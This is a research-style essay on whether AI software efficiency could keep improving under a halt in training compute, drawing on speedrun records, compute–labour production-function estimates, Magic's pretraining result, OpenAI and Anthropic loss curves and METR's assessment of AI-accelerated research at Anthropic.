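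METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 with the help of an AI model. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. That is more than sixfold a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing methods. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented for the contest gave 1.6-fold.

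The invented ideas alone come to about 1.3-fold a year. This underestimates the rate for the whole field, since some of the imported ideas were also new. In the 12th record, for example, a contributor cut the time sharply by switching to a newly released attention library.

Comparing today's records with the original GPT-2 mostly avoids counting gains from catching up to existing methods, because that model used the methods of its day. Gundlach and Whitfill both made this comparison, and METR reports that they found the number of operations needed fell by about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

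Whitfill and Gundlach disagree about the total gain, which also includes fuller use of each chip. Whitfill puts it at 707-fold on fixed hardware, close to Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 700-fold, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost. Karpathy's figures fit the lower estimate better. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy calculates that training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Willison (2026) gives this as a 600-fold fall, or 2.5-fold a year. But part of that fall came from cheaper hardware, which Gundlach estimates reduced costs about tenfold up to 2024. That leaves roughly 60-fold for software, or 1.8-fold a year.

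It is unclear how far the speedrun's methods carry over to large models. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale, but Gundlach finds the gains are nearly as large in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Leading Chinese models such as Kimi K2 have also used Muon, an optimiser that came out of the speedrun. None of the methods clearly depends on scale, so the speedrun is good evidence about scale-independent progress.

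For 2019 to 2023, the ablation experiments imply only a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, while the speedrun's methods imply a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks some of the difference comes from tricks that work only in the contest, but that the experiments probably also left out some real innovations. The true rate of progress at small, fixed scale is therefore probably higher than Gundlach and colleagues first calculated.

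So far, the contest's participants show little sign of running out of ideas. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that the average speed-up per record had stayed steady since January 2025. Using interviews with two of the most active contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took very roughly 16 hours of human work. At that rate, doubling efficiency would take about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a year of one person's time.

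The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR was somewhat surprised that the effort per improvement had not risen. Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, though perhaps only after several more factors of ten.

### Two models with the same training compute

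GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading model in 2020. In 2025 the company released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download and that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. In Epoch AI's comparison, gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

To turn the difference into a rate, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and worked out how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to do as well. The result is equivalent to software progress of about two- to fivefold a year, or between 32- and 3,000-fold over five years.

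This is the highest estimate at fixed compute, and it includes more kinds of software progress than the others. The newer model learned to reason step by step before answering, which neither the speedrun nor Patel and Han's experiments would show. Its developers could also choose training data with tests like MMLU in mind. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that models of a fixed size and compute have improved so much largely because their training data now matches the tasks people want them to do. Millidge thinks a GPT-4-sized model trained on GPT-3's kind of data would be substantially worse on every test.

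The comparison may also leave out the compute of larger models, if any of them wrote or selected part of the training text for gpt-oss-20b. In an example of distillation given by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. After a halt, developers could keep distilling their existing models, but they would eventually run out of better teachers.

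This comparison also covers only one pair of models. Studies of many released models give yearly rates in the same range or higher, but they usually assume that a software gain is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges this assumption and leaves measuring the gains directly at different fixed levels of compute to future work.

### If training compute stopped growing

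The table shows how much progress each result would leave if its yearly rate continued for ten years after training compute stopped growing.

| Comparison | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain per year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, model design only (2019–2025) | 10^19 | 1.24 | 9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2012–2023) | 10^16 | 1.3 | 15 |
| Patel and Han, design and data (2019–2025) | 10^19 | 1.57 | 90 |
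| GPT-2 and the speedrun (2019–2026) | about 10^18 | 1.6–1.7 | 110–200 |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 (2020–2025) | about 3 × 10^23 | 2–5 | 1,000–10 million |

The steady rate in the second row is less dependable than it looks, because most of the 20-fold gain came from the Transformer. The ten years after a halt might bring a much larger gain or almost none, depending on whether anyone made a comparable invention. The rates for model design, data and the speedrun come from many smaller improvements and are more likely to continue for a while. However, all five rates come from years when researchers had increasing compute for experiments.

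For small models, software alone seems to make training about 1.3 to 1.7 times more efficient each year. This is slower than the threefold yearly gain that many forecasts assume, but it would still compound to a large gain over a decade. Only the last row covers large models. Its estimate may be higher because it includes reasoning, better-targeted data and perhaps hidden help from larger models. It may also be higher because inventions that depend on scale are worth more at 3 × 10^23 FLOP than at 10^18. Separating these explanations would require experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues at a far larger scale.

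Forethought draws two opposite lessons from scale dependence. The first, which some measurements support, is that progress at constant compute was slower in the past than people had thought, so it will probably be slower in the future too. The second is that if each new scale makes different methods worthwhile, experience with small models is a poor guide to what researchers would find after a halt at 10^27 FLOP or more. This second lesson is mostly a reason to distrust the measurements behind the first.

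The difference between these rates affects how long a limit on training compute would remain effective. One proposed international agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and its drafters worry that software will undermine the limit by making training three times more efficient every year. At that pace, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fit under the limit in a little over four years. At 1.6-fold a year it would take almost ten years, and at 1.3-fold nearly 18.

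## Whether new methods can be found without more computers for experiments

In a language model, a designer can rescale the signals either before each layer or after it. Switching between the two versions means moving only a few lines of code, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues recall in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that researchers took years to settle which was better. Finding the better version took many training runs, even though both versions take the same amount of arithmetic.

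Researchers can't demonstrate some methods on a small computer. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, though it became very important for much larger models. Someone could have had the idea earlier, but they would have needed a large model to show that it worked.

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a public product. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies. If this compute stopped growing, the pace of software progress would depend on how well additional thinking could make up for the lack of additional compute.

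### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it reads

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

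Suppose that ρ is −0.2, which makes the elasticity 0.83, and that K stays at 1. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.815, and 0.815^(−5) is about 2.8, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. A thousand times the labour makes it about 10 times as fast. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches ½^(−5), or 32, which no number of researchers could exceed.

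| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 323 | no limit |

The equal weights matter as much as ρ does. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the highest possible pace at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

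Holding experiment compute fixed may well cut the returns to software research, r, by closer to two-thirds than the quarter Davidson and Houlden used. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for between 59 and 75% of AI companies' research spending. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its weight in producing research. They assume ρ = 0, which puts no ceiling on research effort, but doubling labour with compute fixed still raises that effort by only 26%. This cuts r to a third of its value. All their estimates of r then fall below 1, and the loop of AI improving AI fades out.

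### Estimates from four AI laboratories

The usual estimates of ρ come from other industries. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, or a ρ of about −0.4. A factory is a poor model of an AI laboratory, so Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

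Whitfill and Wu's method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of compute and labour for the research they want to do. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. On this reading, they were using compute in place of labour, which makes the two substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so when compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, the companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee.

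Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of operations. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, so this version divides each company's research compute by the compute of its main training runs. Those runs grew so fast that a test at, say, a hundredth of their size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to research compute, as buyers do when something gets more expensive and they can't replace it. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

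The gap between 2.58 and −0.10 is too large to be noise, since the standard errors are 0.66 and 0.42 even after Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data. The answer therefore depends on which version is right. They give one reason to doubt the version that counts operations. Adding the size of the main training runs to the calculation changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

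But the version that counts experiments relies on the worst data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. A constant ratio other than a third would not affect the estimate. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also treat all employees as equally skilled and fast.

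Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. The best test would be for a company to give its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. That would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

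### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that fixed compute would probably not hold back AI researchers much at first. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. As the table shows, the results for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 barely differ even when labour increases tenfold.

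Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise their work around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research within weeks. They could also be smarter than the people they replace, which economists' estimates don't cover. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

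Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he judges that an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could surely speed up software progress more than tenfold, and probably more than 30-fold, even on today's chips. Someone who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to accept the range. At ρ = −0.2, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden simulated would make progress about 10 times as fast, close to their median of 8.

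The intuition comes from considering what researchers could do with the same chips, and from talking to people in the field. Researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better, project the results of small runs to large ones, and use the chips more efficiently. But small tests can mislead, which is a problem for many of these ideas. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In the same discussion, quoted at length in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, the team also mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs" before the actual training run.

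#### Small runs and what they predict

A laboratory can replace one experiment with a hundred that are each a hundredth of the size. Paino's remark implies that many of the ideas that pass these small tests would fail in a large model. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes three examples of techniques that help small models but not large ones. The opposite mistake, discarding ideas that work only in large models, may be worse because the laboratory never learns what it missed.

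Researchers use projection to try to catch both mistakes. They train several models of increasing size with and without the new method, fit a curve to each set of results, and check which curve is lower at the size they care about. This has often failed with small models, but Lourie and colleagues found that the main reason was poor tuning. A training run has many settings, such as the learning rate, and small models are very sensitive to them. In a model with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% in a model with 134 million. If researchers try few settings, a new method can look better just because they picked good settings for it by chance.

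Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, they could see no trend. With 64, the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 the curve was accurate. The smallest models train in less than an hour on one chip, so even 256 runs take little compute. Using this method on small models, they correctly answered the old question of where to rescale the signals, finding that it should be done before each layer as models grow.

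This is good evidence that careful work can replace some large experiments. Paino's colleagues might have had fewer failures to explain if they had tuned their small models this thoroughly. But Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer they were looking for, and their largest model was thousands of times smaller than leading ones. They warn that small errors compound when researchers project the loss itself, and they expect research on training data to need different techniques. A lower loss also doesn't always predict what a model can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), an earlier paper by Lourie, only 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

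#### Choosing experiments better

Choosing experiments better has a similar effect to having more compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this effect by letting AI models and 24 human experts direct research on eight problems, such as selecting training data. The models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran all the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less compute (the 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37). In the production function, this is like raising K from 1 to 2.3, which lifts the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 74.

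The compute advantage of leading models had been doubling every three months since December 2025, but their final scores showed no similar acceleration and doubled only about every 15 months. So the models are getting faster at matching experts, but their lead over experts is growing more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick feedback on a single chip, so their results don't cover the difficulty Paino described, where the decisive test is slow and expensive.

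Tests with earlier models show that more compute does little for a researcher who designs poor experiments. *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five AI agents a limited budget to divide among experiments of different sizes. Only GPT-5.4 improved its results, and it used little of the budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), giving OpenAI's Codex agent much faster chips didn't improve its research papers, whose average score from an automated reviewer went from 4.51 to 4.26. Better judgement could therefore have improved results before compute became the limit.

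Researchers can also stop unpromising experiments early. The automated system in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) learned up to 2.4 times as much from its budget that way. But early stopping favours methods that do well quickly over those that need a long run or a large model, which may look poor at the start.

#### Getting more from the chips

Paino's warning hardly applies when researchers find a faster way to do exactly the same calculation. The model learns the same things as before, so nobody has to train it to the end to check that it still works. The gains are limited, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

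Davidson sees a larger gain in running more experiments. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, so their number keeps growing after hardware progress stops. This doesn't help if the experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, because the number of experiments that size depends only on how the laboratory divides its chips. Davidson answers that software progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

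That is a strong point against the strictest version of the objection, but it proves less than Davidson suggests. Measured software efficiency also rose because methods such as the Transformer improve efficiency more in larger training runs. This could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

Developers can sometimes avoid large experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, refining a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too much time or experiment compute. The company instead focused on GPT-5, which took less compute to train, and made it the best model at the time. Davidson argues more generally that AI can keep improving as long as one route to progress, such as better training data, stays open.

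Even so, Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at only 10 to 40%. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Many important methods came from experiments that used little compute. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in each original paper's experiments. The experiments for the Transformer ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one modern chip could do in a day or two.

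Barnett then asks which of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a strict cap on computing resources. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine took hardly any operations to develop because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation, but these could still need a lot of hardware at once. One method for spreading a model over many chips took a negligible number of operations but required the capacity of about 50 H100s.

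These figures leave out much of the compute needed to find new methods. Published papers omit the failed experiments that came before the successful ones, and often omit the later tests in large models that Paino's remark is about. Josephson reports that the improvements which help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The Transformer is one of these improvements, and its first experiments took little compute, so validation must account for most of the total.

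The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continued with a fixed stock of chips, the number of such innovations researchers could develop would fall by 60% each year. This probably overstates the problem, since Barnett expects researchers with capped compute to run smaller experiments and stop them sooner.

### Chinese laboratories

Despite American export controls on chips, DeepSeek came close to matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. This looks like a natural experiment in software research with scarce hardware. Barnett concludes from the 36 innovations that export controls are unlikely to slow such research much.

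DeepSeek didn't have to discover most of its methods, however. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five, and even that count is probably too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Other laboratories, many with more chips, had run the experiments behind the rest.

Distillation is another possible explanation, since it lets a company benefit from the compute behind someone else's stronger model. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek's quick progress is less surprising if the company did a lot of distillation, but that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese companies have been catching up. Their success therefore shows that a laboratory can follow closely with much less compute. In a worldwide halt, nobody's supply of chips would grow, and there would be no better-equipped leader to follow.

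### Magic's result

Catching up cannot fully explain a more recent result. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. The run cost around $500,000 and used about half as much compute as GPT-3. Magic compared losses on several kinds of text, including its own code and code it had bought from other start-ups. The table shows how many times less compute Magic needed to match each of three open models.

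| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Solutions to maths problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Magic's lead over the best recent models is smaller. Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times more efficient than Kimi K2, which leaves Magic about 10 times ahead of them on code. Magic also benefited from specialisation, choosing its training data for programming and AI research and giving less weight to subjects such as local news and sport.

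Magic says the gain came from tens of changes to the model's design, the training method and the data. Its tests combine several of Davidson's suggestions. For each change, it trains three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if the trend suggests it will help at scale. It found, as Paino did, that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It therefore tests its methods at a tenth of full scale every few weeks, and at full scale every few months.

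Those large tests took about 41 times as much compute as the run that matched DeepSeek, not counting smaller experiments. The matching run used 1.6 × 10^23 operations, while Magic's three earlier full-scale models, trained between late 2024 and July 2026, used 7.2 × 10^23, 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^24. Magic might have managed with fewer or smaller runs, but the discovery cost far more than the $500,000.

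Magic still used little compute by the standards of the industry. Its full-scale runs, including a final one ten times larger than the matching run, together took less compute than DeepSeek used for the single run behind V4 Pro. The world's chips could support many searches of this size even if their number stopped growing. However, Magic was able to build on years of published research by laboratories with more chips, and later searches might have fewer unused ideas to draw on.

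## Whether AI-assisted research is now moving software ahead of hardware

The leading laboratories have far more chips than Magic, and their researchers increasingly work with AI systems. If those systems have begun to speed up software progress, new models should be improving faster than the growth in computing power can explain. For a long time, outsiders could rarely check this because laboratories rarely published the losses of their models. OpenAI did so in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December.

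### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models (models straight out of pretraining) on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training. The table gives values that Cornelißen lists. Assuming natural logarithms, the last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
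|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model with breakthrough results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Most of the improvement in loss after GPT-4 came late, starting with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older.

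Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier pace and takes less than one at the later pace. With so few models, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

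### What steady growth would look like

If a laboratory multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its loss should fall by less each year. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the usual finding that loss follows a power law in compute. Under a power law, each year's increase removes the same percentage of the loss that more compute can still remove. If that removable loss starts at 0.40 and shrinks by a fifth a year, total loss falls by 0.08 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third. If steady software progress is added, the yearly drops still shrink, because software progress also raises effective compute.

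So something changed at OpenAI, but the size of the change is hard to work out because it depends on L₀, the part of the loss that no model can remove, and nobody knows L₀ for this sample of code. The table shows how fast effective compute would have had to grow for three guesses at L₀. It starts from a loss of 0.90 at the break and uses the constants mentioned earlier, which imply that halving the removable loss takes 90 times as much compute.

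| Assumed L₀ | Yearly growth of effective compute before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 25-fold |

These figures are rough because the constants come from general text, and loss on code may respond differently. Still, the middle column looks stranger than the last. Developers of notable models were increasing training compute about fourfold a year, and software gains should have added to that. Growth of 20 to 40% a year suggests that OpenAI was hardly scaling up its base models, or that it was using better software to make them cheaper rather than better. The contrast in 2026 is therefore partly due to how little the loss had changed before.

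### Why the loss began to fall faster

Mowshowitz thinks the record should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. He quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, saying that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. On this view, AI systems help researchers find better training methods, which make the loss fall faster.

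The timing makes it doubtful that AI-assisted research started the break. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a model released in March 2026 probably began training before the end of 2025, using methods that researchers had found even earlier. To have started the break, AI systems would have had to make a large difference to pretraining research during 2025. Pachocki expects the big effect later, writing that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI could check how much AI contributed by recording who or what proposed each change to its training method and measuring how much each change lowered the loss. A better test would be to give randomly chosen research teams less AI help than others.

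A pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, prefers an explanation that doesn't involve help from AI. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, people had been finding improvements all along and OpenAI released them together, which is also how the solver CPLEX made its 1998 jump. A backlog of this kind is real software progress, but it gives a false impression of the current pace. Later models can test this explanation. If it is right, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog, perhaps within a few more models, whereas the fall should continue or get steeper if AI-assisted research is the cause.

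The same post also points to hardware. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud. Once the company solved its problems, it could use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a few overlapping training runs of increasing size. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

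Mowshowitz's reading of the graph partly supports this. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model for its time, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so some of the fall in loss in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models to a level it had already reached with a bigger one. Knowing the training compute of each of the 13 models would show how much of the rest of the fall came from larger runs. If OpenAI trained its 2024 design on 2024 data with 2026 amounts of compute and got nearly the same loss as its new models, compute would be the main cause.

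#### Could the measurement be wrong?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

The published losses may not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o on. Suppose a piece of code has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is 1.01. The model looks worse by 0.10, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

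An uncorrected tokenizer switch could therefore have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and 2026. It would not explain why the loss fell in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The company could settle this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

The effect of the small sample is harder to judge. All the models predict the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all similarly. But if OpenAI trained its newer models on more code like its own, their loss on this sample would fall faster than their loss on other text. Comparing losses on several kinds of text, as Magic did, would show whether OpenAI's break appears outside its own code.

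### Anthropic's record

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One likely reason is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so the values aren't directly comparable.

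This makes a pure measurement error less likely, because a quirk of OpenAI's code sample would hardly affect Anthropic's curve. It also fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up after two slow years, which would give it a sharper break than a competitor that had kept going. But neither a backlog at OpenAI nor its delayed growth in compute explains why Anthropic sped up. Either faster AI-assisted research or larger training runs at both companies could explain that.

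### Why capability indexes did not break

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no break at the time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, and neither does a similar index from METR. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a possible explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason step by step or try several approaches, as well as in how well they predict. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indexes, so the scores reflect both kinds of progress. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly in token use before 2026 and more in prediction afterwards, which could keep the total on a fairly steady path.

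*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan likewise writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but hardly changed loss.

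The METR researchers present their idea as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same fixed number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under a tight limit should follow the loss more closely and therefore show more of a break in 2026.

The indexes are a reason for caution about the sevenfold figure. Loss misses a kind of software progress that was large from 2023 to 2025, so software as a whole sped up by less than the loss suggests. But the indexes can count gains from hardware as software progress. A model that reasons for longer uses more computation for each answer, so some of its higher score comes from hardware.

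### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team with the combined working time of two to three people spent eleven weeks at the company, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

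The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On these figures, scores would be rising about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help.

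METR is also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is the best evidence so far that software has begun to outpace hardware. For a rough estimate of the size of the change, suppose that software and compute each produced half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assumed for the field as a whole. If compute still contributes 0.5 times the old pace and the total is now 1.9 times the old pace, software contributes 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. With a total of 1.5, the low end of METR's interval, software's contribution would have doubled, and with 1.1 it would have risen by only 20%.

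METR reports that AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR that there are "signs of life".

#### Missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up other developers. That is plausible, since a description of an efficient training method would help competitors. But according to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks. These would be the most useful evidence for judging whether software could keep progressing without more hardware, and readers have to trust METR's judgement on both.

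Anthropic's public statements have been cautious. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

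#### Other readings of the same scores

The 1.9 figure depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz explains that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, a larger model family, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. A jump from a larger model would be partly due to hardware, so on this reading software accounts for less of the acceleration.

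METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

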